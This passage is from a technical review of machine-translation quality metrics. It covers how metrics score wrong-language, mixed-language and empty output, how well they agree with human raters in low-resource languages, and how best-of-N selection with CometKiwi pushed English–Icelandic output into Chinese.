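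MetricX-25 scored the English higher than the mixture in 16 segments, even though it had a Chinese reference and a label naming the target language. This result is discouraging, and there is little other outside evidence on whether the label helps. The other metrics with a reference, including COMET-22, scored the mixture higher in every segment.

COMET-22 scored the mixture at least as high as the wrong language in only three of ten English–German segments. Knowles and colleagues attribute the Japanese–Chinese result to the words that the mixture shares with the reference. Shared words can't be the full explanation, because the mixture in the English–Spanish test also took words directly from the reference, and COMET-22 scored it at least as high as the German translation in only four of ten segments. Distance between languages probably contributes. In the swap test, COMET-22 penalised distant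 languages much more than related ones, and English is much further from Chinese than German is from Spanish.

Knowles and colleagues leave open how a metric should score mixed text, since that depends on the readers. A bilingual reader might find the mixture and the English equally easy, but a reader who knows only Chinese would understand some of the mixture and none of the English. This makes the ranking by CometKiwi and MetricX-25 hard to defend when the user asked for Chinese.

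The researchers also tested a finer distinction, using 20 English sentences, each in British and American spelling. They submitted the set three times, labelling the target as English, British English or American English. No metric's preferences changed with the label. CometKiwi preferred each spelling nine times and tied twice, while Polycand-2 scored the American version higher in 16 cases. If a metric ignores the language label, adding one to the test data won't stop it from favouring a variety that wasn't requested.

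### Empty strings and unreadable output

Empty translations are a useful comparison because they are gross failures that contain no language. Knowles and colleagues tested them in 2024 with ten English segments, ten phrases, ten words and ten punctuation marks or other characters. BLEU and chrF gave every empty translation a zero. COMET-22 gave lower scores when more text was missing, which is reasonable because omitting a paragraph is more serious than omitting a comma. MetricX-24 and xCOMET gave them scores in the middle of their range or higher. GEMBA-ESA usually gave them its lowest score but occasionally its highest.

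The MetricX-24 result is surprising because Juraska and colleagues trained the metric with synthetic empty translations and saw large gains. But their test measured whether an empty string ranked below a real translation of the same source. An empty string with a middling score can pass that test, but the score would still distort an average or exceed a fixed threshold.

In the reverse test, the source and reference were empty and the translation was a punctuation mark, word or phrase, as if a system had invented it. MetricX-24 scored some of these higher than any real translation in the WMT news test. Such faults could have had practical consequences in 2024, when WMT's organisers used MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-XL, which are closely related to MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, to decide which systems human raters would assess. Knowles and colleagues objected to that choice.

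The 2025 results were no more consistent. Knowles and colleagues found that MetricX-25 still scored empty translations around the middle of its range. Even mr7.2.1, the prompted metric that had done best on mixed text, scored some empty translations of whole segments in the top half of its range, though it gave most empty translations very low scores.

*MSLC25* also includes ordinary low-quality translations. The researchers saved a Japanese–Chinese system at six stages of its training, from nonsense to medium quality, and translated the WMT news test with each version. CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had trouble ranking the worst versions. The very worst version's output was almost entirely unreadable, but UvA-MT rated it about as highly as the strong systems entered in the competition. Early versions tend to repeat themselves, and repetition is easy for a language model to predict,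 which may explain the high probability behind this rating. The comparison calls for some caution because the metrics scored the six versions document by document and the competition entries segment by segment.

This matters for low-resource languages because their translation systems are more likely to produce such output. A metric that ranks strong systems well can still be unreliable for weak ones. In 2024, the same researchers noted that xCOMET gave nearly identical scores to all their weakest English–German systems, and advised developers in low-resource languages to choose metrics that separate bad from mediocre.

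### The cost of an error in different languages

The tests so far compare two versions of a translation to see which scores higher. *XQ-MEval* measures how much a metric deducts for errors of the same severity in different languages. GPT-4o inserted major errors (additions, omissions, mistranslations and spans left in English) into professional translations of 102 English sentences, and native speakers removed the unsuccessful attempts. The nine target languages include Lao and Sinhala, neither of which has MQM ratings for metrics to learn from.

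The team combined the errors to make translations with one to five errors each. Its published scores start at one error, so the best available estimate of how much one error worsens a learned metric's score is the change from one error to two. The table gives the extremes among the nine languages. All scores except MetricX are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Metric | Average with one error | Smallest cost of a second error | Largest cost of a second error |
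|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 86.5 (French) to 92.6 (Japanese) | 3.2 (Sinhala) | 6.2 (German) |
| CometKiwi | 74.5 (Lao) to 80.4 (Sinhala) | 6.0 (Vietnamese) | 7.7 (Sinhala) |
| xCOMET | 63.7 (Lao) to 91.5 (German) | 8.3 (German) | 17.3 (Sinhala) |
| MetricX-23, 0 best | 1.5 (German) to 3.5 (Lao) | 0.7 (German) | 2.0 (Lao) |

COMET-22 deducts about half as much for the second error in Sinhala as in German. These differences add up, and Sinhala translations with five major errors average 79.6, higher than German translations with three, which average 75.8. xCOMET has the opposite bias. German translations with four errors score 66.1, while Lao translations with one score 63.7. Metrics can therefore be too lenient or too harsh in a low-resource language, and knowing that a language lacks ratings isn't enough to predict which.

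Of the four metrics, CometKiwi's scores vary least across languages. *XQ-MEval* measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across languages divided by the mean. For translations with one error, it is 2.4% for CometKiwi, 2.5% for COMET-22 and 22.8% for MetricX-23. The MetricX-23 figure exaggerates the difference because good translations score near zero on that metric, so the standard deviation is divided by a small mean. As a share of the full scale, the standard deviation is a little over 2% for both MetricX-23 and COMET-22.

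String metrics also penalize errors unevenly across languages. In this dataset, an error-free hypothesis is identical to the reference and scores 100 on chrF++, so the drop caused by the first error can be measured exactly. It ranges from 8.6 points in Sinhala to 25.5 in Chinese. Chinese words have few characters, so replacing one word breaks a large share of the character sequences around it.

The reported scores combine all four error types, and only about a quarter of the errors are untranslated spans. *XQ-MEval* therefore doesn't establish how much metrics penalize a stretch of English in a Lao or Sinhala translation. GPT-4o also chose where to put each error separately in each language, so some of the variation may arise because the spans were longer or more important in some languages than in others.

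### Rare languages and real output

Constructed tests can identify a cause because the researchers control what changes. In the English–German part of *MSLC24*, for example, the correct and wrong versions are both competent human translations of the same source, so quality probably doesn't explain why CometKiwi fails to rank the German first. But the researchers also decide how often the fault occurs, so these tests don't measure how many real translations are in the wrong language. They also don't establish whether a translation system's own mixtures resemble hand-made ones. Knowles and colleagues caution against extending their results even to natural code-switching.

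The languages tested are also mostly large ones. The requested languages for the wrong-language and mixed-language items in the swap test and the two MSLC sets are only Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese, German and Spanish. ACES adds Marathi and Catalan, but the wrong language is always a close relative of the requested one. Lao and Sinhala occur only in *XQ-MEval*, where the foreign text is always English and one native speaker instead of two checked the errors. None of these tests pairs a low-resource target language with a distant third language, as in the Icelandic output that switched to Chinese.

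## Agreement with human raters in low-resource languages

Researchers test metrics on real system output by asking people to rate the translations and comparing those ratings with the metrics' scores. The usual statistic is Spearman's ρ, which measures how similarly a metric and the raters rank the same translations. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed order.

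### Real translations in 144 directions

The broadest comparison uses Met-BOUQuET, a collection of human ratings that Alastruey and colleagues built for *Omnilingual MT*. It covers 161 translation directions and 119 language varieties, and 73% of the directions don't involve English. Three raters scored each sentence from 1 to 5 under an extension of XSTS that also accounts for register and the surrounding paragraph, and the median score became the sentence's rating. In a trial on 14 directions, raters agreed more closely under this protocol than under plain XSTS, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 compared with 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement). Noisy ratings are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low correlations.

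The researchers classed a language as high-resource if it had at least 50 million translated sentences, and as low-resource otherwise. They then computed ρ separately for each of the 144 directions that had reference translations, and averaged it within four groups:

| Metric | High to high (34 directions) | Low to high (36) | High to low (32) | Low to low (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 0.418 | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.389 |
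| CometKiwi | 0.541 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.325 |
| xCOMET | 0.601 | 0.559 | 0.447 | 0.385 |
| MetricX | 0.599 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.619 | 0.575 | 0.470 | 0.489 |
| Best reference-free metric without a language check | 0.619 | 0.517 | 0.320 | 0.436 |

CometKiwi's correlation with human ratings is 40% lower for translation between two low-resource languages than between two high-resource ones. chrF++ is not trained on ratings, so it has little advantage to lose in low-resource languages. It has the lowest correlation of any metric in the first column, but a higher one than CometKiwi in the other three.

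The figure for each of the five named metrics comes from that metric's best configuration, which may include the language check that the team added. CometKiwi's 0.395 must include it, since no reference-free metric exceeded 0.320 in that group without it. The last row is therefore a better guide to what a selection system gets from a quality estimator alone. Its lowest figure, for translation from a high-resource language into a low-resource one, rises to 0.470 with the language check, which suggests that wrong-language output causes much of the disagreement with human raters.

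The benchmark also leaves out some of the worst cases. In the second of two rating rounds, the team dropped several translation directions because more than 80% of the first batch had received the lowest score.

BLASER 3 has the highest score in every column. It takes sentence vectors from OmniSONAR, an encoder designed for more than 1,600 languages, and passes them to a small network that predicts the rating. Only the small network is trained on human ratings, so training on a few languages cannot damage the encoder's coverage of the rest. In a separate comparison on 77 translation directions, BLASER 3 reached an average ρ of 0.55, compared with 0.47 for MetricX-24 and 0.43 for xCOMET.

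That lead disappears for translation out of English, where BLASER 3 scored 0.46 and MetricX-24 scored 0.47, compared with 0.65 and 0.52 into English. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that the encoder works better on well-formed source sentences than on translations that contain errors. BLASER 3 also had an advantage over its rivals because its training data included about 30,000 ratings from the same benchmark, in the same 77 directions.

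French–Zarma, English–Plains Cree and English–Egyptian Arabic were among the directions with the lowest correlations. The first two had very few good translations, which left little variation in quality for a metric to measure. In the Egyptian Arabic set, many translations had the right meaning, but raters often marked them down for lacking fluency or for being in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. None of the metrics reflected either problem. Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic share a script and much of their vocabulary, so this substitution is harder to detect than Chinese in place of Icelandic.

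### Eleven African language pairs

String metrics did even better on African languages. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used 12,768 human ratings of news translations from English, French or Portuguese into eleven languages, including Hausa, Luo and Wolof. The ratings measure adequacy, or how fully a translation conveys the source. The translations came from commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Google Translate and, for most language pairs, two older open models.

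| Metric | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| SSA-COMET | 0.630 |
| AfriCOMET | 0.552 |
| chrF | 0.506 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.490 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | 0.427 |
| mr7.2.1 (prompted Gemma 3) | 0.380 |
| COMET-22 | 0.363 |
| CometKiwi | 0.244 |
| Polycand-2 | 0.132 |

Polycand-2 shows the risk of relying on constructed tests alone. It did well on the mixed Japanese–Chinese examples, but its scores for ordinary African-language translations were almost unrelated to the human ratings.

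The average correlation with human ratings across the metrics in the competition passed 0.4 for only two of the eleven language pairs, English–Amharic and Portuguese–Nyanja. It was lowest for Portuguese–Emakhuwa, at 0.147. Some very weak baselines lower these averages, and the best metric for each pair does better. Each translation had only one rater, and errors in the ratings lower every metric's correlation.

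The top two rows show that suitable data can improve agreement with human raters. AfriCOMET has the same basic design as COMET-22 but uses an encoder with additional training on African languages. SSA-COMET adds training ratings from the same collection as the test set, which raised ρ from 0.552 to 0.630. Some of that gain may come from the close match between training and test data. Neither result establishes that African training data makes a metric better at catching wrong-language output, because an average correlation doesn't isolate those cases.

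### What WMT found in 2025

A metric's correlation with human ratings across a whole test set depends both on how well it identifies sources that are hard to translate and on how well it identifies the best translation of a given source. Only the second matters for best-of-N. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured the second more directly in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. For every source, they took each pair of translations and checked whether a metric ordered them as the human rater did, counting a tie as correct if the rater also gave a tie. The table below reports this as segment-level accuracy. The system-level figure measures how well a metric ranks whole translation systems.

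The comparison included twelve LLM judges (prompted general-purpose language models) and two baselines deliberately given incomplete input. Sentinel-cand scores a translation without the source or a reference, and sentinel-src scores the source without the translation. The figures are averages over 14 language pairs.

| Scorer | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
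| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so its accuracy of 0.193 should be the share of pairs that the human raters tied. A scorer that ordered every pair at random would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. CometKiwi's 0.484 is modestly better than that but slightly below the accuracy of sentinel-cand, which has no information about what the translation should mean.

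The LLM judges ranked systems well but were poor at ranking translations of the same sentence. On the latter task, Claude 4 scored 0.352, below the estimate for random ordering, probably because it gave identical scores to many translations that the human raters distinguished. Ties matter less when thousands of scores are averaged for each system, but in best-of-N selection they leave the choice among the top candidates to chance.

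chrF's strong performance surprised the organisers, who had seen learned metrics win in previous years. They note that the 2025 texts were longer and deliberately difficult, and the languages more varied. Some translation systems had also been tuned to score well on learned metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. Lavie and colleagues still do not consider the result fully explained.

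### Catching the worst translations

Several systems in the 2025 competition produced the wrong language, dialect or script. Some produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri (a language of northern India and Nepal), or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters. The automatic metrics that the organisers used to choose systems for human evaluation did not flag any major problems with this output.

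Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each scorer identified catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with a human ESA rating below 10 out of 100. They used the cut-off that worked best for each scorer and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic) and recall (the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged).

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
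|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| Claude 4, prompted | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

The high percentages for Egyptian Arabic are misleading. Many scorers, including sentinel-src, got exactly 76%, probably by flagging every translation. If so, about 61% of the translations were catastrophic, and the 84% for GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi is only a small improvement on flagging them all. The second human rater did much better, at 98%.

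CometKiwi does better here than in the ranking of ordinary translations. Only Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and one other LLM-based metric beat its average over six languages. However, the organisers chose each cut-off using human ratings of the same translations. A system in real use has no such ratings, and a cut-off from one language may not suit another.

chrF's 17% for Serbian is puzzling. With a Cyrillic reference, chrF should score a translation in Latin letters near zero and catch it easily. Perhaps many of the catastrophic Serbian translations had a different fault, or the raters accepted some of the Latin-script output.

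For Icelandic, both LLM judges in the table did better than the second human rater. Wrong-language output was not the main problem there, and people often disagree about whether a poor translation deserves a 5 or a 15.

### LLM judges in 2026

A year later, LLM judges led at both segment and system level. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprinted official WMT26 results for eight priority translation directions. At segment level, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 without a reference, compared with 0.610 for COMET-22, 0.601 for chrF and 0.426 for CometKiwi. At system level, it scored 0.924 and chrF scored 0.890.

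Newer models probably explain part of the change, since a judge based on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 at segment level. But WMT also changed its segment-level measure to one that correlates the size of score differences between translations with the size of differences in human ratings. Giving two translations of nearly equal quality the same score lowers a metric's result only slightly under this measure, whereas the 2025 accuracy measure counted such a tie as a full mistake.

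The reprinted figures are averages over the eight directions, so strong results in large languages could hide weak ones in small languages. They don't show that an LLM judge can rank Maltese or Emakhuwa translations reliably.

Even between Chinese and English, LLM judges often disagree with experts. The Hunyuan team used TransRubric, its own prompted judge, to score 651 translations ten times each. The scores varied little from run to run, with an average standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 15.6 points across ten human annotators. But TransRubric agreed with experts about which of two translations was better in only 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, even though the experts had based their scores on the annotators' scores.

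Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists the organisers' findings paper under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) similarly reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters outperformed traditional neural metrics at ranking systems. The 2025 results are a reason for caution, because GPT-4.1 was also excellent at ranking systems but much less reliable at ranking translations of the same sentence.

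### Fine-tuning for Maltese and Basque

An earlier study, *COMET for Low-Resource Machine Translation Evaluation* (Falcão, Borg and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a few hundred ratings could adapt COMET-22 to a new language. Volunteers rated English–Maltese and Spanish–Basque translations, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who failed a control item, such as a translation with unrelated text inserted in the middle. This left 628 ratings for Maltese and 635 for Basque. They used 428 and 435 of these for training and 100 per language for testing.

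| Metric | ρ, English–Maltese | ρ, Spanish–Basque |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.488 | 0.236 |
| COMET-22 | 0.421 | 0.326 |
| COMET-22 after fine-tuning | 0.542 | 0.354 |

The Maltese gain is substantial, especially since COMET-22's encoder does not cover Maltese. The Basque gain is too small to mean much with 100 test items.

String metrics did well in the African study but not in Basque. BLEU, chrF and a third string metric all ranked the same system first out of three, and BLEU put it about 12 points ahead of the others. Human raters ranked that system last, giving it an average of 64 out of 100, compared with 82 and 83 for the other two. COMET-22 also ranked it last, but by only 0.01.

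COMET-22 was much worse at ranking poor translations. Falcão and colleagues assembled 100 translations per language from the lower part of the rating range. On these, ρ fell from 0.421 to 0.137 for Maltese and from 0.326 to −0.011 for Basque, and neither of the lower values differed significantly from zero. Some fall is inevitable, because any correlation shrinks when a sample covers a narrower range of quality. But selection systems for low-resource languages often have to choose among poor translations, so they depend on how well the metric ranks translations in this range.

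One possible cause is the training data. Falcão and colleagues reconstructed how COMET-22's developers had rescaled human ratings to between 0 and 1, and found that the procedure set about 38% of them to exactly 0. When weak and worthless translations are both labelled 0, a model can't learn from those labels to tell them apart.

In a preliminary experiment, the same team tested COMET-22 on 200 English–Icelandic translations. Its training data contained no Icelandic ratings, but it reached a ρ of 0.589, which is high compared with the other results in low-resource languages. Fine-tuning on 10,000 Icelandic ratings raised this to 0.673.

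### Why a good correlation can accompany a bad choice

A correlation takes every translation into account, whereas best-of-N delivers only the one with the highest score. Suppose a system samples ten candidates for a sentence. A metric ranks nine of them exactly as a human would, but gives the highest score to the worst one, a fluent passage in the wrong language. That candidate is nine places too high, and each of the others is one place too low. With *d* as the number of places by which a candidate is out of position, Spearman's formula gives

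$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\,(9^2+9\cdot 1^2)}{10\cdot 99} \approx 0.45$$

This correlation is higher than the average that CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET achieved between low-resource languages in Met-BOUQuET, yet the metric has selected the worst candidate. When a metric ranks the worst of *n* candidates first and orders the rest correctly, ρ is 1 − 6/(*n* + 1). With 100 candidates, ρ is 0.94, but the system still outputs a translation in the wrong language.

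A metric can also have a low correlation and still pick the best candidate every time. If it always ranks the best of 100 candidates first and orders the other 99 at random, its average correlation is only about 0.03.

Rare faults add a second problem. Suppose that one sample in 200 is in the wrong language, and that the metric always gives such a sample the highest score. A test set of 200 independently sampled translations would contain one on average, and would contain none 37% of the time. In best-of-N, the fault becomes more likely to reach the user as the list grows:

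| Candidates sampled | Chance that the delivered translation is in the wrong language |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 1,024 | 99% |

The correlation of 0.589 for Icelandic has the same problem. It comes from translations by systems that entered WMT, and those translations probably contained little Chinese. It shows how well COMET-22 ranks ordinary Icelandic translations, but a selector that samples a thousand candidates from a model with poor Icelandic also has to rank candidates in Chinese.

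## Best-of-N selection: the English–Icelandic experiment

Tan and colleagues ran such a selector on the WMT24 test texts. They translated from English into Icelandic and, for comparison, between six pairs of well-resourced languages: English into Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and Russian, and Japanese into Chinese. They used five sizes, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (3B to 72B), of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weights language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the models no extra training or example translations.

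For each source, the researchers sampled 1,024 candidates at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes only the least likely words at each step. They then drew smaller sets from those candidates, with sizes in powers of two, to see what a system would produce with less sampling. From each set, they selected the candidate that CometKiwi scored highest. They evaluated the selected translations with six other metrics, all of which use a reference translation: BLEU, chrF++, COMET-22, xCOMET, MetricX and ReMedy. Leaving CometKiwi out of the evaluation reduces metric interference, the inflation of scores that results when the same or a related metric is used for both selection and evaluation.

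### Better translations into Japanese

On average over the six well-resourced pairs, scores on the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ scores peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. In English–Chinese, for example, best-of-1,024 selection raised the 7B model's xCOMET score from 73.6 to 79.1, above the 72B model's single-sample score of 77.3. The 7B model's BLEU score rose only from 35.2 to 35.4, well below the 72B model's 40.6.

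English–Japanese was the only pair with human ratings, and there the raters mostly sided with the learned metrics. These are the mean ESA scores out of 100, from 50 segments per model size:

| Model | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

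Best-of-N selection raised scores at every model size, and the 72B model's selected translations scored slightly higher than the human reference, which averaged 73.49. Tan and colleagues overstate the results when they conclude that small models with 1,024 samples consistently beat larger models with one, often by a wide margin. The 3B model's selected translations scored below a single sample from the 32B model, and the 14B model's beat a single sample from the 72B model by only 0.42 points. Differences that small mean little with 50 segments. The 3B model even scored higher than the 7B model when each produced one sample.

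Still, CometKiwi was a useful selector for Japanese. Its main attraction is that it saves memory. With eight samples, the 14B model roughly matched a single sample from the 72B model on several learned metrics, and it needs at least 28 GB of graphics memory instead of 114 GB. People with modest hardware therefore have the most reason to combine a small model with heavy sampling, but that combination failed in Icelandic.

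### Worse translations into Icelandic

In Icelandic, chrF++ fell substantially and BLEU also fell as the number of candidates grew for the 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B models, but not for the 72B model. All the learned metrics rose steadily, including those that compared the output with a correct Icelandic reference. Tan and colleagues attribute the conflict to candidates that switch into unrelated languages such as Chinese, which score lower on string metrics but higher on learned metrics.

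When Zouhar and colleagues substituted Chinese for Russian, COMET-22 still scored the Chinese above fluent Russian on the wrong subject. An accurate Chinese translation may well also score above Icelandic that makes no sense, even with the reference available, which could explain the rise in the reference-based scores.

The fall in chrF++ was much larger for Icelandic than for the well-resourced pairs. A fall alone would be weak evidence, since string metrics also slipped in those pairs while the Japanese ratings rose. Tan and colleagues published the selected translations of one randomly chosen English passage, about independent oversight of jails, and these show the cause of the Icelandic fall.

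| Candidates | CometKiwi score of the winner | The selected text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | Icelandic function words around invented ones |
| 4 | 0.311 | More of the same |
| 16 | 0.357 | Similar, with the English "task force" given an Icelandic ending |
| 64 | 0.361 | Similar, with the Polish word *tylko* for "only" |
| 256 | 0.414 | Broken Icelandic with a long stretch of Chinese in the middle |
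| 1,024 | 0.804 | The Icelandic word *Af*, then Chinese to the end |

None of the first four texts is a usable translation. The one selected from 16 candidates uses the Icelandic word for a computer program in a text about jails. Sampling 64 candidates instead of one raised the score by only 0.06, because none of the model's candidates were in good Icelandic.

The Chinese is much better. In the text selected from 256 candidates, it correctly conveys the end of the passage, about policies that keep staff safe and reduce reoffending. In the last text, it covers the whole passage. Its opening sentence is ungrammatical, and "smart" in "smart policies" is translated with the Chinese word used for smart devices, but a Chinese reader would understand nearly everything. A rating of 0.80 is reasonable for a Chinese translation like this.

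The mixed text scored only 0.05 more than the best text without Chinese, while the almost entirely Chinese text scored 0.44 more. Knowles and colleagues found the same pattern in their hand-made examples: CometKiwi usually scored mixed-language text lower than a translation entirely in the wrong language. More sampling would therefore tend to replace output that is partly in the wrong language with output that is entirely in it.

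For this passage, an Icelandic reader lost very little when the system switched to Chinese, since the alternative was gibberish. The chrF++ score would still fall, because the gibberish contains common Icelandic words that also occur in the reference, such as *ekki* ("not") and *og* ("and"), while the Chinese shares almost no characters with the reference. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from replacing one useless translation with another. How much depends on how often the models wrote passable Icelandic, which only a human evaluation could establish.

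### How a rare fault becomes the usual output

The Chinese appeared only in the larger sets of candidates, which is typical of a rare fault that scores well. If 1% of a model's samples are mixed-language and outscore all the others, the system delivers one of them with probability

$$P(N) = 1 - 0.99^N$$

This is 15% for 16 candidates, 47% for 64, 92% for 256 and over 99.9% for 1,024.

Tan and colleagues do not report how often Qwen2.5 switched languages in Icelandic, so the 1% is an assumption. Measurements on other tasks suggest that it is a realistic order of magnitude. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five small open models in the ordinary way and gave them prompts whose answers should contain no Chinese, but between 0.5% and 1.2% of the responses contained some. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) measured how often larger models' responses contained stray Chinese or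 Japanese characters. The last two columns below apply the formula to those rates.

| Model | Responses with stray characters | At least one in 64 samples | At least one in 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 35% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 31% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 3% | 34% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had no such responses in the test. These are all 2025 models, and the rates depend on the languages tested. Deng and colleagues found more switching into Chinese from Thai and Arabic than from the other languages they tried.

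The last two columns give the chance that at least one sample contains a stray character. The chance that the system delivers such a sample is lower, because a single misplaced character does not give a mediocre translation a high score. To calculate that chance with the formula, the 1% has to count only samples that are in the wrong language and outscore all the others.

The formula also assumes the same rate for every sentence, which is unlikely. Suppose a model switches languages in 10% of its samples for one sentence in ten, perhaps because the vocabulary is difficult, and never for the rest. The average rate is still 1%, but with 1,024 samples only about 10% of the delivered translations would have the fault, instead of nearly all of them. Predicting the damage from heavy sampling therefore requires a separate rate for each sentence, or at least an estimate of how widely the rates vary.

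### How far selection can move a model

Researchers often describe the strength of a selection method by how far it shifts the output from what the model would produce by itself. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(*y*) is the model's probability of producing translation *y*, and π<sub>N</sub>(*y*) is the probability that best-of-N delivers it, then

$$D_{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_N(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

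The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if selection changes nothing. The expression on the right is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers used it as the exact value. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the samples almost never repeat, as is normal for a paragraph of text.

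The bound grows slowly:

| Candidates | Upper bound on the divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 |

Doubling a long list of candidates adds only about 0.69 nats to the bound on divergence. Shifting a model from 1% wrong-language output to almost 100% requires a divergence of at least about ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The bound for 64 candidates is too low to allow that, but the bound for 1,024 is 5.93 nats, enough to change the language of nearly everything the system delivers. This can happen even though a small divergence is commonly taken as reassurance and, as Beirami and colleagues explain, implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities.

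Beirami and colleagues' example of a loose bound has the same structure. A model produces one of two outputs with equal probability, and the selector always prefers the second. However many samples it draws, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the second output's probability can't exceed 1. Similarly, once nearly every delivered translation is in Chinese, further sampling can hardly increase that share, although it can still find higher-scoring Chinese translations.

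The divergence measures only the size of a shift, and the selector determines its direction. With 1,024 samples and the same divergence bound in both cases, selection produced Japanese that human raters judged to be better, but it produced Chinese for Icelandic users.

A second limit is easier to apply and holds for any selector, however bad. Drawing *N* samples gives any particular output *N* chances to appear, so selection can make it at most *N* times as likely. If a fraction *p* of a model's samples are in the wrong language, the fraction of selected outputs in the wrong language is at most *Np*. For *p* = 1% and 16 candidates, the limit is 16%, close to the 15% from the exact formula.

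How much sampling is worthwhile also depends on the data behind the selector. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for a scorer that learns from *M* human comparisons between outputs. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where *K* is the permitted divergence. Beyond about log *M*, a larger *K* brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Because *K* itself grows as the logarithm of the number of candidates, a scorer trained on ten times as many relevant comparisons can support roughly ten times as many samples. In their experiments, a 70B model stood in for the human judges and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule fitted the results closely.

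Those experiments covered general prompts, and CometKiwi learned from ratings instead of comparisons, so the rule can't give a safe number of candidates for Icelandic. It does imply that a limit suitable for Japanese may be far too high for a language with few ratings or none. It is hard to decide which comparisons count as "relevant". COMET-22 ranked ordinary Icelandic translations fairly well without any Icelandic ratings, so ratings in other languages evidently help with that task, but they don't help a metric recognise that a Chinese translation is wrong when the request was for Icelandic.

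### Why the largest model escaped

The 72B model used the same 1,024 samples and selector, but its chrF++ score didn't fall. There are two likely reasons, and Tan and colleagues' results can't distinguish between them.

It may switch languages less often. Halving the fault's rate roughly doubles the number of samples needed to reach the same risk. If all sentences have the same rate, the fault must occur in no more than about one sample in 10,000 to affect fewer than one in ten delivered translations at 1,024 candidates.

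The other possibility is that it writes better Icelandic. A Chinese candidate with a score of 0.80 beats gibberish at 0.36, but it may lose to a good Icelandic translation. A strong model could then produce some Chinese candidates and still have an Icelandic one selected. Qwen3-235B is from a later generation of the same family and over three times as large, yet it still produced stray characters in more than 2% of responses, which suggests that this possibility matters.

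A strong model only postpones the failure. If a wrong-language candidate can outscore the best Icelandic one, a long enough search will find it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a reason not to rely on model size. It compared language models of different sizes optimised against the same kind of imperfect scorer. The larger models performed better overall but gained less from the optimisation, much as in the Japanese ratings. However, the gap between the imperfect score and the true one was about as large as for small models, and true quality peaked at a similar divergence from the original model. The Icelandic result may differ because switching languages is a distinct fault that a competent model rarely produces, whereas a scorer's many small biases affect models of every size.

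### Related experiments since 2025

The Icelandic experiment covers one low-resource pair, one family of models and one selector. Nobody rated the Icelandic output, and there is no count of how many selected translations contained another language. No direct replication seems to exist, but three later studies used quality estimators in the same way.

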